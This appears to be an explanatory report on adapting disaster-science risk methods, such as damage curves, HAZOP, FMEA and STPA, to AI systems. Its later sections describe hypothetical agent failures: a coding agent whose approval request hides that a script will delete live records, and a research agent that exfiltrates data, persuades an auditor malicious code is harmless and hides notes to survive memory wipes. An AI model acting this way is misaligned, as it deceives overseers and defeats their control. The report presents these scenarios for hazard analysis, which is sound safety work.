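# Using disaster-science methods to assess and monitor the risks of AI

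## What disaster science offers and why it has been applied to AI

Disaster science covers the fields that study floods, earthquakes, storms and industrial accidents, and the practical work of limiting the harm they do. Hydrologists, seismologists and safety engineers developed its methods for specific jobs, such as choosing the height of a levee or licensing a nuclear power station. In the 2020s, emergency-management scholars, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers and regulators began to ask whether the same methods could help them assess AI as a possible source of large-scale harm. This work is separate from using AI to predict and respond to natural hazards, which the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, describes in *Disaster Management*.

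### Hazard, exposure, vulnerability and risk

Risk is the likelihood and severity of harm, resulting from hazard, exposure and vulnerability together. A hazard is a process, event or property that could cause harm, whether or not anyone is in its way, such as a river overflowing near a town. Exposure means the people, systems and assets that the hazard can reach, such as the houses on low ground and the electricity substation. Vulnerability means how badly the hazard harms them. After a flood, a house with a concrete floor and high wiring dries out, while a timber house may need rebuilding.

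The United Nations definitions are similar to these, but the one for exposure is narrower. *Understanding disaster risk*, a page on the UN's PreventionWeb service, defines exposure as covering people, infrastructure and other "tangible human assets located in hazard-prone areas". Stolen data are not tangible, and a flaw in widely used software is not tied to a geographic area, so an assessor of AI needs the wider definition, which covers whatever the hazard can reach.

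Disaster agencies often write the relation as risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability. The factors are multiplied because if any of them is zero, so is the risk. For example, a flood in an empty valley harms nobody. Otherwise the formula is a shorthand, not a physical law. PreventionWeb's *Disaster risk* uses "product" in one sentence and "combination" in another, and "combination" is closer to what assessors compute. "Hazard" also has a different meaning in the formula, where it is the probability that an event of a certain intensity will occur at a certain place.

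An example with invented numbers shows why a single multiplication is not enough. Suppose every house in the town is worth €200,000 and the assessor sorts floods into three sizes.

| Flood | Chance per year | Houses reached | Share of value lost | Loss if it happens | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 5% | 100 | 10% | €2 million | €100,000 |
| Large | 1% | 400 | 25% | €20 million | €200,000 |
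| Extreme | 0.2% | 1,000 | 60% | €120 million | €240,000 |

The assessor multiplies along each row and then adds the rows, which gives €540,000 a year. Deeper water reaches more houses and does more damage to each one, so exposure and vulnerability both depend on the size of the flood. The extreme flood contributes most to the total, although the town has the least evidence about it.

An average also doesn't show the pattern of losses. Another town with the same average might lose €540,000 every year to wet cellars, never face a catastrophe, and need quite different protection. PreventionWeb calls the risk from frequent, low-impact events "extensive" and the risk from rare, high-impact events "intensive".

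### Floods, earthquakes and industrial accidents

Flood hydrologists rely on water levels that gauges on many rivers have logged for decades. They can take the highest level of each year, fit a statistical curve to those values and use the curve to estimate the return period of a given height, which is the average interval between floods at least that high if conditions stay the same. This assumption, called stationarity, fails when a city paves over land that drains into the river or when the climate shifts. PreventionWeb advises starting from historical events and then adding forward-looking changes such as a warming climate.

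Seismologists have sparser records, because centuries can pass between large earthquakes on the same fault. They combine statistics on small earthquakes with physical models of how strain builds up in rock and how shaking travels through the ground. The March 2024 edition of PreventionWeb's *Disaster Risk* describes the general technique, in which modellers reproduce the physics of a phenomenon, generate many synthetic events by computer and use them to fill out the historical record. The results can indicate an order of magnitude. Seismologists still cannot reliably predict the day and place of the next large earthquake, but they publish probabilities over years or decades, and engineers design buildings to withstand the shaking those probabilities imply. Useful safety work is therefore possible even when a hazard is unpredictable in the short term.

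Safety engineers need to estimate the risk of a reactor meltdown before many have happened, so they reason from the plant's design. A fault tree traces an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts with one failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and traces what could happen next, depending on which safeguards work. Engineers assign probabilities to the events in these diagrams and combine them to estimate the probability of an accident that may never have happened. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study as the first large-scale use of both diagrams. The approach works when engineers can identify in advance the important ways the plant could fail.

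AI fits none of these traditions neatly. Records of AI accidents are short, and developers replace the models involved within months. No physical theory connects the way a developer trains a model to the damage it will later do. Failures are also hard to list in advance. Jackson and colleagues point out that AI systems work in open-ended settings, have opaque decision logic and can fail in ways that mask the error. They add that capabilities can improve suddenly and that the harm depends heavily on how people behave.

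### The order of the work

PreventionWeb follows the workflow of ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management, which runs from scoping through identification and analysis to evaluation. With monitoring, warning and checking added, the work in the river town goes like this:

1. **Find the hazards.** The assessor looks at the river, but also at the storm drains and the old dam upstream.
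2. **Estimate likelihood and harm.** This is the arithmetic in the table above, with an honest range around each number.
3. **Judge the result.** The council decides whether it can tolerate a 1-in-500 chance each year of losing €120 million. Hydrology cannot settle that. PreventionWeb leaves the level of tolerable risk to communities and those with a stake in the outcome.
4. **Monitor.** Technicians put a gauge upstream and watch it.
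5. **Warn.** An early warning system joins knowledge of the risk, monitoring, communication and a prepared response. A gauge reading that reaches nobody, or reaches people who have nowhere to go, protects no one.
6. **Check.** After each flood the assessor compares the forecast with what happened and corrects the model.

Agencies find monitoring easier to standardise than warning. When experts revised the UN's hazard profiles for 2025, users asked to know whether and when a warning would reach them. Protocols differed too much between countries, and warning systems were far more developed for storms than for many other hazards. The experts settled for a section on monitoring alone, as the UNDRR and International Science Council's *Update of the UNDRR-ISC Hazard Information Profiles* (2025) explains. (UNDRR is the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction.)

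### A few terms from AI

An AI model is a trained program. A large language model, for instance, takes in text and produces text. An AI system is a model together with the interface, tools and "scaffolding" that a company builds around it. Scaffolding is the software that feeds the model instructions and acts on its output. An agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps with little human direction, using tools such as a web browser. A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable models.

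Assessing a model is different from assessing the system that uses it. One company may put a model behind a chat window while another connects the same model to its payment system, so the same mistake can have different consequences. Jackson and colleagues therefore use the system as their unit of assessment.

A capability evaluation tests what a model or system can do, including dangerous tasks such as finding and exploiting a flaw in software. Frontier developers already use these tests to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. But a high score does not by itself mean the risk is high. Jackson and colleagues treat capabilities as sources of risk, because harm also depends on who uses the system and how well the targets can defend themselves.

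### Who proposed the transfer, and why

Ali Asgary, a professor of disaster and emergency management at York University in Canada, had spent some twenty years with his colleagues using AI to detect and predict hazards. In 2023, he argued in *We need to prepare for the public safety hazards posed by artificial intelligence* that AI was itself becoming a source of risk, large enough to be included in every phase of emergency management: prevention, preparedness, response and recovery.

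Emergency managers usually sort human-made hazards into intentional and unintentional ones. Asgary kept both classes, putting criminal use of AI to do harm in the first and human error or technical failure in the second. He added a third for AI that escapes human control, because either a deliberate act or an accident might cause such an escape. He complained that governments had focused mainly on other concerns. Their risk guidelines dealt with biased algorithms and individual rights, and their national strategies with the danger of falling behind other countries.

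Asgary proposed using a risk matrix, a grid that sorts hazards by frequency and consequence. By the rule he describes, a hazard with high frequency or high consequence counts as high risk, so a loss of control that could kill many people goes into the top class however unlikely it is. In the version on PreventionWeb, the assessor multiplies a likelihood score by an impact score, each from 1 to 5. The same event, with likelihood 1 and impact 5, gets 5 points out of 25. These two established methods therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the kind of AI risk that worried Asgary. His article makes a good argument for putting AI on the agenda of emergency managers, but it does not estimate the risks or provide frequencies that would help to choose between the methods.

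The disaster agencies have so far moved only slightly towards his position. UNDRR and the International Science Council maintain a standard list of hazards for governments, researchers and planners. The revised list, in UNDRR's *Hazard Information Profiles (HIPs)* (2025), has 281 entries, down from 302 in the first edition. They range from avalanches to financial shocks, but don't include AI. The nearest entries are the seven cyber hazards in PreventionWeb's *2025 Hazard Information Profiles (HIPs) online reference* (2025). The profile for one of these, PreventionWeb's *Malware*, mentions AI only as something that makes the hazard worse, because attackers can use it to write malicious code that alters itself to avoid detection.

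The UN's definition of a hazard is broad enough to include AI, since it covers any human activity that may cause injury, damage or disruption. The criteria for listing a hazard are stricter. When experts drew up the original list, they included a hazard only if it could affect a community, had measurable extent in space and time, and allowed people to act both before and after it occurred. They excluded underlying drivers of risk, such as climate change, and complex human activities that they could not reduce to a few distinct hazards. AI as a whole looks more like one of these exclusions, but a narrower entry, such as one for an agent that damages computer systems without authorisation, might qualify.

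The 2025 revision made accidents of that kind harder to classify. The older list had one entry for misconfigured software and another for systems that fail to work together. UNDRR and the International Science Council report that the revisers reorganised these and three other cyber entries into four new ones: advanced persistent threats (long, concealed intrusions), denial of service, supply chain attacks and social engineering. All four involve an attacker, so a faulty AI system that causes harm without one now has no obvious cyber entry, although its effects might fall under another entry, such as power outage.

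The gap matters in practice because UNDRR uses the list to standardise hazard names in disaster-loss databases. Losses that fit no listed hazard are hard to count later, and flood hydrologists start by counting past events. The numbering system leaves room for additions, and the revisers recommended that future reviews look harder for emerging hazards. They also noted that nobody had done comparable work on exposure and vulnerability.

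AI policy provided a more pressing reason to look at other fields. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma": governments that act early may lock in measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people unprotected. Seismologists and reactor engineers have long faced this dilemma. According to the report, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which set out how they will manage risk as their models improve. Most such efforts remain voluntary. In a foreword, India's minister for electronics and information technology, Ashwini Vaishnaw, writes that the world's risk management frameworks are immature and have few quantitative benchmarks.

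Legislators have begun to ask for risk assessments without saying how to do them. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to assess catastrophic risks, which it defines by outcomes of more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but it doesn't specify how to estimate the likelihood of those outcomes. The Code of Practice under the European Union's AI Act goes further. Under Measure 3.3, providers of the most advanced general-purpose models are to model systemic risks using "state of the art" methods. Jackson and colleagues found that the Code doesn't define the phrase and that specialists don't agree on what would satisfy it.

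Developers and regulators who have to fill that blank will naturally turn to industries with decades of practice in quantified risk assessment. Jackson and colleagues also draw on these industries but warn against copying their classical methods, which assume that engineers can specify and bound the failures. The Code also places its duty on model providers, but another company that later builds on the model may control much of what determines the harm, including the tools the system can use and the people it can reach.

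## Separating the hazard from who is exposed and how vulnerable they are

The river town's table had one column for the houses a flood reached and another for the share of their value lost. Assessors fill in columns like these using a hazard map, an inventory of what stands in the mapped area, and a damage curve, which links the severity of the hazard to the loss. Keeping hazard, exposure and vulnerability separate lets a town see which of them it can change.

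### Flood depth, shaking and damage curves

A flood map shows how deep the water would be at each point in a flood of a given return period. The assessor lays the inventory over the map, reads the depth at each building and uses the damage curve to convert that depth into a fraction of the maximum possible loss. Suppose a house could lose at most €150,000, the 100-year flood would leave a metre of water in it, and the curve gives 0.4 at that depth. The estimated damage is €60,000. Repeating this for every building and several sizes of flood produces a table like the town's.

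Huizinga, de Moel and Szewczyk (2017), in *Global flood depth-damage functions*, assembled such curves for 214 countries and six classes of asset, from homes to farmland. They separated the fraction lost at each depth from the maximum loss in money. For most classes, each continent has an average curve, while each country has its own maximum losses, which for buildings come from construction costs. They therefore assume that a metre of water destroys the same fraction of a house in Haiti as in Brazil, unless the assessor adjusts for local building materials, but the maximum loss differs between the two countries. CLIMAAX's *Maximum damage estimation*, part of a European climate-risk toolkit, combines maximum damage and fraction lost in the same way for windstorms.

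The curves are based on past floods and expert judgement, and the evidence is uneven. In Africa, Huizinga and colleagues found quantitative data for only four countries: Malawi, Mozambique, Nigeria and South Africa. Because the curves use depth, they also leave out other causes of damage, such as the speed of the water. The researchers tested the method by comparing its estimates with recorded losses from floods in New York City and Jakarta.

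For earthquakes, the map gives the strength of shaking at each place, and the inventory must include how each building was constructed. A fragility curve then gives the probability that a type of building will reach a particular state, such as collapse, at that strength. If the probability is 10% for old brick houses and 1% for reinforced ones (invented figures again), the assessor expects 20 collapses among 200 brick houses and 2 among 200 reinforced ones. Reinforcing the brick houses changes their fragility curve but not the shaking. PreventionWeb describes another function that converts damage into losses or numbers of people injured, homeless or killed. Some models also add secondary perils, such as fires started by the earthquake.

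### The three components applied to AI

The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of harm. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-Related Risk*, accept this kind of definition but consider it too coarse for deciding what to do. They take volcanic risk as their model. Nobody can stop an eruption, but a government can refuse building permits near the volcano, which reduces exposure, or plan evacuations and build shelters, which reduces vulnerability. When the hazard is a technology, a government can sometimes remove it too, as several countries did by banning asbestos.

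They give an AI example each for hazard, exposure and vulnerability. A system that detects skin cancer may be more accurate than a doctor and still miss a tumour, with fatal results, so the main concern is the hazard. A recommender system, which chooses the videos or products people see online, usually does little harm to any one person, but a very large number of people are exposed to it. With social robots that keep older people company or teach autistic children, the main concern is the users' vulnerability. These robots reach few people, in controlled settings, and their typical mistake is to misread an emotion.

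Exposure and vulnerability can also combine to make a system worrying, as when a recommender reaches many people and exploits their weaknesses to sell them things. People who don't use AI systems can be exposed too, since the energy these systems consume adds to greenhouse gas emissions, which affect everyone.

These examples help an assessor decide where to intervene, but they don't show which system is riskiest, because Zanotti and colleagues judge each component as high or low without measuring it.

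The approach is most useful for general-purpose AI, which companies can adapt to many tasks, including some the developer never considered. Zanotti and colleagues call large language models "multi-hazard systems" because the same model might give a wrong diagnosis, make a bad stock-market forecast or help someone write malware. They also class many AI systems as "experimental technologies", the philosopher Ibo van de Poel's term for technologies that people haven't used enough to know their risks and benefits. Anyone assessing a model before release will miss uses that nobody has thought of, and anyone assessing it after an accident will learn little about the uses that haven't gone wrong yet.

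An assessor cannot reduce a hazard without knowing what it is. But even without a complete list of hazards, a regulator can keep language models out of medical diagnosis, limit the number of early users and give priority to protecting children.

Zanotti and colleagues acknowledge that a limited release can miss some harms, because these may appear only once much of society uses a system. A larger release reveals more but puts more people at risk. They see no easy solution and recommend continuous monitoring.

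### Adding responses to the model

Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Assessment*, start from the model of hazard, exposure and vulnerability that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, uses for climate risk. They add a fourth component from later climate research, response, which covers the measures already in place against the risk.

Each component of risk breaks down into "drivers". For a system that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, the hazard drivers include poor training data and a decision process that nobody can inspect. Exposure covers defendants and legal principles such as equality. Vulnerability includes poverty and judges' failure to understand the system's limits. One response is a rule against using postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity.

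Drivers of risk can add up, combine to produce a particular effect or trigger one another in a chain. Biased data do more damage in an opaque system, for example, because lawyers are less likely to spot the bias. Novelli and colleagues therefore want regulators to classify a system by the situation in which people use it. They criticise the AI Act for relying mainly on broad fields of application, such as education or law enforcement.

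The numbers their method produces are judgements. They place likelihood and severity on a five-by-five matrix and concede that someone else might draw its boundaries differently. They then test whether the resulting restrictions are proportionate by scoring the legal values on each side and dividing one side by the other. In the reoffending example the ratio is 4, the top of their acceptable range of 1 to 4. Lowering a single score on the protected side from 4 to 2 would raise the ratio to 8 and call the classification into question.

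A careless assessor could also count the same safeguard twice, because Novelli and colleagues treat a lack of oversight as a driver of vulnerability and existing oversight as part of response. Disaster researchers sometimes use a similar fourth component, called capacity, though they usually treat it as part of vulnerability, as Zanotti and colleagues note. Either approach works if each safeguard is counted only once. Listing safeguards separately makes it easier to compare the risk with and without them, which is useful if they might fail.

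### Vulnerability to catastrophe

In *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2024, first published in 2018), Liu, Lauta and Maas apply the distinction between hazard, exposure and vulnerability to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse in humanity's prospects. They argue that researchers have concentrated on hazards large enough to destroy humanity directly and paid too little attention to the fragility of societies. They describe a hazard as "what kills us", a vulnerability as "how we die", and exposure as the link between the two.

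They sort vulnerabilities and exposures by how they arise. The four types of vulnerability are:

- **Ontological**, which comes with being human, such as the need for food and air.
- **Passive**, which persists because nobody has built a defence, for example against asteroids.
- **Active**, which is a by-product of what people have built, such as security flaws in computer chips used worldwide.
- **Intentional**, which someone maintains on purpose. An intelligence service may leave a software flaw unrepaired so that it can use the flaw against a rival.

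This sorting matters for policy because laws can do little about the first type and much more about the others. It also widens the range of AI risks worth assessing. Liu and colleagues suggest that AI surveillance could weaken deterrence by exposing hidden nuclear weapons, or that propaganda and job losses could damage the trust that countries need to deal with other threats. A modest hazard might then contribute to a catastrophe. Their evidence comes from studies of past civilisations, some of which collapsed after small shocks. It does not provide a probability for a modern collapse.

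UNDRR examined a similar idea in its 2023 report on hazards with "escalation potential". According to the article *What could go wrong?*, the report covers hazards that could start a global cascade when they combine with matching vulnerabilities and exposures.

The scheme of Liu and colleagues is better for finding neglected problems than for calculating risk. They list misaligned AI, whose goals conflict with human interests, as an intentional vulnerability, but they also list AI as a source of indirect exposure and as a technology that poses hazards. An assessor who wants to multiply the components first has to assign each item to only one of them.

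### A worked example

Suppose a public agency uses an AI system to decide claims for housing benefit. In this example, a harmful error is a wrongful refusal, and caseworkers review refusals before they take effect. All the numbers are invented.

| | First version | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful errors (hazard) | 1 per 10,000 decisions | 1 per 20,000 decisions |
| Decisions per month (exposure) | 50,000 | 200,000 |
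| Errors per month | 5 | 10 |
| Share of errors uncaught (vulnerability) | 20% | 20% |
| Harms per month | 1 | 2 |

The new version makes half as many errors per decision, but the agency uses it for four times as many decisions, so the number of harms doubles. An evaluation of the model alone would show only the lower error rate.

For an individual claimant, the chance that a decision ends in a wrongful refusal has halved, from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 100,000. Both results are correct, so an assessor has to say whether the figure is for the individual or for everyone together. The agency also needs to know who used to decide the extra 150,000 claims. If human clerks wrongly refused claims more often than the AI system does, the change could reduce the total number of wrongful refusals even though the AI system now causes more of them.

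The agency could return to one harm a month by changing any one factor. It could halve the error rate again, limit the system to 100,000 decisions or help caseworkers to miss only 10% of errors. It could also continue payments during an appeal, which would make each wrongful refusal less damaging without reducing the number. The same approach gives a wider list of measures:

| Component | In the river town | For an AI system |
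|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Hold back water upstream | Correct known errors, restrict what the system can produce, ban it from critical tasks |
| Exposure | Refuse permits on low ground | Limit users, decisions, tools and access to other systems |
| Vulnerability, including responses | Raise the wiring, plan evacuations | Train reviewers, provide appeals and a manual fallback, protect children and other vulnerable users |

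### Where the method struggles with AI

Flood assessors can draw a damage curve, which relates water depth to loss, because they can measure the depth in metres at each house. AI has no equivalent unit. A capability evaluation scores the model rather than the hazard at the place where it does damage. Assessors have almost no measured curves that link the severity of an AI failure to the resulting loss, and a general-purpose model might need a different curve for every use.

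Some narrow measurements are possible. For example, the benefit agency could put known errors into the caseworkers' queue and count how many they miss. The result would apply only to those caseworkers with that workload, and might not hold at another agency. Flood assessors face the same problem when they apply one region's curve to another, but they can often check it against past floods.

Exposure to AI is also harder to map, because it depends more on access and reliance than on location. A town can count the houses on its flood plain, and the number usually changes slowly. Zanotti and colleagues note that ChatGPT reached a million users in five days. Even a perfect count of users would leave out a defendant whose judge consults an AI system, or a patient whose hospital relies on software built on somebody else's model. An inventory of exposure to AI therefore has to record who uses a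 system, whom its decisions affect and which services would stop without it.

The most serious problem with calculating risk from separate factors is that releasing an AI system changes hazard and exposure together. New users bring new tasks, and some of those tasks produce errors or misuse that did not appear in the trial. Attackers who adapt to defences link the factors still more closely. By contrast, building another house on a flood plain exposes more property but hardly changes the river.

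In the benefit example, suppose the 150,000 extra claims are more complicated than the original 50,000, and the improved system makes one harmful error in every 5,000 of the extra claims. It makes 2.5 errors a month on the old claims and 30 on the new ones. If caseworkers still miss 20%, there are 6.5 harms a month, not 2. If the extra work causes them to miss 40%, there are 13. The multiplication is still valid within each group of similar cases, but it fails when the assessor applies an error rate from a small trial to a much larger and different population.

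### What an assessor can conclude without measurements

The agency can sometimes estimate how much a factor has changed without knowing its actual value. If the cases and the quality of review stay the same, halving the error rate while quadrupling use doubles the harm, whatever the original error rate was. Before expanding use, the agency can therefore set a rule that use may not grow faster than the error rate falls unless review also improves.

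Limiting exposure can also cap some losses. An AI agent with no way to reach the payment system cannot send money, and one with a firm spending limit of €1,000 a month cannot directly spend more than that. These caps depend on the limits working, which engineers can test, and they don't cover indirect losses, such as those from a leaked password.

An assessor can rank some systems by risk without assigning numbers. If two hospitals use the same diagnostic system on similar patients, the one with more patients and weaker review has the higher total risk. If the hospital with more patients had stronger review instead, the ranking would depend on how much stronger the review was, which labels such as "high" and "medium" do not show.

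Even then, a rough measurement may be enough. Suppose the agency will tolerate 1.5 harms a month and expects ten errors, as in the table. It can expand if caseworkers miss no more than 15% of those errors, so it only needs enough evidence to tell whether the miss rate is above 15%.

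## Finding hazards before an accident has happened

The benefit agency knew what to count because someone had already identified wrongful refusals as the harm to worry about. Someone assessing a new system has no list of harms to start from. A river town can compile one from its records of past floods, since the next flood will probably resemble an earlier one, but a chemical company has to find the hazards of a new plant before an accident happens. Industrial engineers therefore go through the design in a fixed order and ask the same questions at every point, so that they rely less on what happens to come to mind.

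### Working through flows and parts

A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, starts from the drawings of a plant. A team of designers and operators divides the drawings into sections and agrees on what should happen in each. The team then takes each flow and applies a list of guide words to it, such as "no", "more" and "reverse". For each deviation, the members ask what could cause it and what would follow. For a pipe that feeds acid into a heated vessel, part of their record might look like this:

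| Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| No flow | Empty tank or closed valve | The reaction stops and the batch goes to waste |
| More flow | Valve sticks open | The reaction overheats and the vessel may burst |
| Reverse flow | Higher pressure in the vessel than in the pipe | The hot mixture runs back into the storage tank and reacts there |

The team also notes the existing safeguards and decides whether to add another, such as a valve that closes when the flow reverses. A feed pipe's designer normally thinks of acid moving in one direction. Because "reverse" is on the list, the team has to discuss backward flow even if none of them has seen it happen.

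Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with the parts of a system. For each part, an engineer lists the ways it can fail, the effect on the rest of the system and the signs that would reveal the failure. An acid valve, for example, could stick open, stick shut or leak. Engineers were using FMEA on military technology as early as the 1940s, according to *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024).

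Many engineers also score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores. If a valve that sticks open gets 9 × 3 × 4 = 108 and a leak gets 4 × 6 × 2 = 48, the engineer deals with the valve first. The products only rank the failures, and don't mean that the valve is 2.25 times as dangerous as the leak.

Both methods would find the stuck valve. HAZOP is more likely to find the reversed flow, which can happen even when the pipe, valve and vessel all work properly.

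### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that software has made it much harder to anticipate accidents in which no part breaks, and that engineers need a different method to find them. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains that method, which is called system-theoretic process analysis (STPA).

One of Leveson's examples is the Mars Polar Lander. The spacecraft had sensors in its legs to detect touchdown, so that the software could then switch off the descent engines. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. This was normal, but nobody had written it into the software requirements. In Leveson's account, the software treated the false signal as a landing and switched off the engines 40 metres above the surface. In another example, a rental company in Washington State fitted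 its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The device disabled cars while they were being carried on the local ferries, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived to clear the decks.

Leveson argues that engineers can study parts separately only if the parts behave the same way alone as they do together and don't affect one another through feedback. Many software-heavy systems don't meet those conditions. She therefore treats safety as a problem of control. Some person or device has to keep the system within limits, and accidents happen when that control is inadequate, which can be the case even when no part has broken.

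Engineers who prefer component-based methods can reply that they can list such events too. "Sensor signals touchdown while the legs unfold" could go into an FMEA as a failure mode, and a HAZOP team might find it by applying the guide word "early" to the touchdown signal. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar position, that assessors can adapt FMEA, fault trees and STPA to advanced AI. It also calls for scenarios in a form that lets assessors attach probabilities, which STPA alone does not provide.

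In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) is less hopeful about FMEA. Engineers can measure how often a hardware part fails at random, but an average failure rate does little to help them find a software flaw, which has a definite cause and remains until somebody changes the design. Khlaaf still considers FMEA useful for finding component defects as part of a broader assessment.

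According to Leveson, in every comparison STPA has found all the accident scenarios that the older methods found and many more, at lower cost. In some comparisons the analysts did not know that an accident had already occurred, and only those using STPA found its cause. Blind tests like these could be strong evidence, but Leveson invented the method, and the handbook refers readers to workshop presentations instead of giving the results. Without knowing who was on each team, a reader can't tell whether the method or the analysts made the difference.

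The loss of the lander does not settle the argument either, because the information that could have prevented it already existed. Any of the three methods might have worked if someone had used it to ask the sensor engineers and the programmers the same question.

### A coding agent, its supervisor and its permissions

Suppose a company lets an AI agent write and run code. A permission system allows harmless commands, blocks forbidden ones and holds the rest until a human supervisor approves them. The analysis of this example follows the four steps in the handbook.

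The analyst begins with losses, which are outcomes that people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a simple way to find them, in which the analyst lists what each of these people values and then turns each value into its opposite. With a calendar agent, the user values privacy, so a leak of private information is a loss. The other guests want prompt updates, so a late update is another. With the coding agent, the company values its customer records, so one loss is their destruction.

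The analyst then looks for hazards, which in STPA are states of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside it are at their worst. This is narrower than the usual meaning, because the system's designers must have some control over those states. The designers of a nuclear plant can control the release of radioactive material, but they cannot control the wind and may not be able to move the nearby city. One hazard for the coding agent is that a command changes live customer records and the company cannot restore them. The analyst turns this hazard into a constraint that no command may change live records unless the company can restore them.

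The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives orders and what information comes back. The supervisor gives the agent tasks, approves or refuses its commands and can stop it. The agent sends commands to the company's computers through the permission system. Test results come back to the agent, while the supervisor receives approval requests with the agent's explanation attached. Whoever or whatever gives orders bases its decisions on a "process model", a picture of the current situation. The supervisor's picture comes mostly from the approval requests.

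For each order in the diagram, the analyst considers four ways in which it could become unsafe. For the supervisor's approval, they might be:

| What happens to the approval | Example |
|---|---|
| The supervisor withholds it | The agent cannot run the command that would restore damaged records |
| The supervisor gives it | The command deletes live records that the supervisor takes for test data |
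| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The supervisor approves a script before the agent has finished changing its settings |
| It lasts too long | The agent reuses the approval for a test on live records later in the day |

Finally, the analyst works out how each of these could happen. Suppose the agent writes a clean-up script that deletes old test data. Later, during another task, it changes a settings file, and the script now points to the live records. The agent then asks to run the script, explaining that it deletes old test data. The permission system holds the command for approval. The supervisor reads the request carefully and approves it, and the script deletes the live records. The permission system worked as specified and the supervisor followed the procedure, but the supervisor believed the script would delete only test data, and nothing in the request showed otherwise.

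The analyst also has to consider orders that are right but have no effect. The supervisor might notice the mistake and stop the agent, only for the commands already in the queue to keep running. These scenarios lead to three requirements:

1. Before asking for approval, the permission system shall determine which data a command will change and display this to the supervisor, without relying on the agent's explanation.
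2. An approval shall cover one run of one command and shall lapse if any file or setting that the command uses has changed.
3. When the supervisor stops the agent, the permission system shall cancel all queued commands and report any that it could not cancel.

Engineers can test each requirement before release. For example, they can change the settings file after an approval and check that the command does not run. The analyst still has to deal with withheld approvals, perhaps by letting a second supervisor approve a restoration, and then repeat the process for every other order in the diagram.

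A HAZOP team could have foreseen the deletion of the records by applying the guide word "other than" to the data that a command changes. An FMEA that considered only breakdowns would probably have missed it, because the permission system did not break down.

### What the trials on AI found

Frontier developers' published safety frameworks mention using workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts to identify hazards. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found no systematic method in these frameworks. He and a few other researchers have tried to show what such a method would add.

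Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to three systems: a statistical model that warns of sepsis in premature babies, a learning program that sets insulin doses, and tools that generate images for storyboards. Rismani's sources ranged from a preliminary meeting and a published paper for the sepsis model to eight interviews and a 15-person workshop for the image tools.

In the sepsis case, the analysis found that a doctor might trust an imperfect warning too much, or misread it, and make the wrong diagnosis. The model could still do well in an accuracy audit, because the danger comes from the combination of model and doctor. If hospital policy requires doctors to act on every warning, the software effectively controls them, although its designers meant it only as an aid. Rismani and colleagues also found that developers often train models on data collected earlier by another group and have no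 way to report problems back to that group.

The researchers turned these lessons into a guideline called PHASE. It extends STPA to cover the loss of things such as privacy and creativity, and accidents that occur because safeguards have not kept up with retraining or wider use. The lead author checked the hazards against published research and with experts, and students on a graduate course tried the guideline. The researchers do not report that an outside team has repeated the analyses. They say an accuracy audit could have missed the sepsis hazard, but they did not run one to test this.

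Mylius chose a more capable system, an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might try to steal its code. He took the scenario from a "safety case", a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, which other researchers had sketched. From a list of 18 hazards he pursued one, in which the agent sends confidential data outside the company, and he worked out four ways in which the safeguards could fail:

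- The security team detects an attempted theft but delays the shutdown, because the research is urgent and the team lacks the authority to overrule its managers.
- The agent persuades a human auditor that malicious code is harmless.
- A bug leaves the agent's memory intact when the company tries to wipe it between tasks, and nobody checks.
- The agent hides notes to itself in ordinary files, so that wiping its memory does not help.

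Mylius says that dealing with such problems would strengthen the safety case. But the safety case was a sketch that was not meant to be exhaustive, so finding gaps in it is an easy test for STPA. He acknowledges that another systematic method might have found the same problems. His reviewers included John Thomas, co-author of the STPA handbook, and he reports no independent repeat of the analysis.

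*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) applies three methods to a coding agent inside a typical frontier developer, reconstructed from public documents. It uses one of them, systems-theoretic early concept analysis (STECA), to examine the companies' published safety rules as if they were an early design, and reports about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The documents identified someone who could expand the agent's use, but named nobody to carry out four important tasks, including incident reporting and exercising the power to pause or restrict the agent.

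With STPA, the team found that an order to shut down the agent could arrive after the harm, because either the decision procedure was slow or the warning was late. Their remaining method, the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), traces how ordinary variation in people's work can add up to an accident. With it, they found problems that develop more slowly. For example, after a model upgrade, the monitoring may still be tuned to the old model. Reviewers also tend to read the agent's explanation together with its code, and then check whether the two match instead of judging the code independently. The supervisor in the worked example was at risk of making the same mistake.

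Carlucci and colleagues argue that testing the model alone would have revealed none of this. They also dropped one scenario, in which data leaked out as a side effect of the agent's work, because the safeguards they had assumed made it unrealistic. Their evidence is limited because a company may have someone in charge of a task without saying so publicly. They have not confirmed that any of the hazards occur in practice, leaving that to developers with access to internal records.

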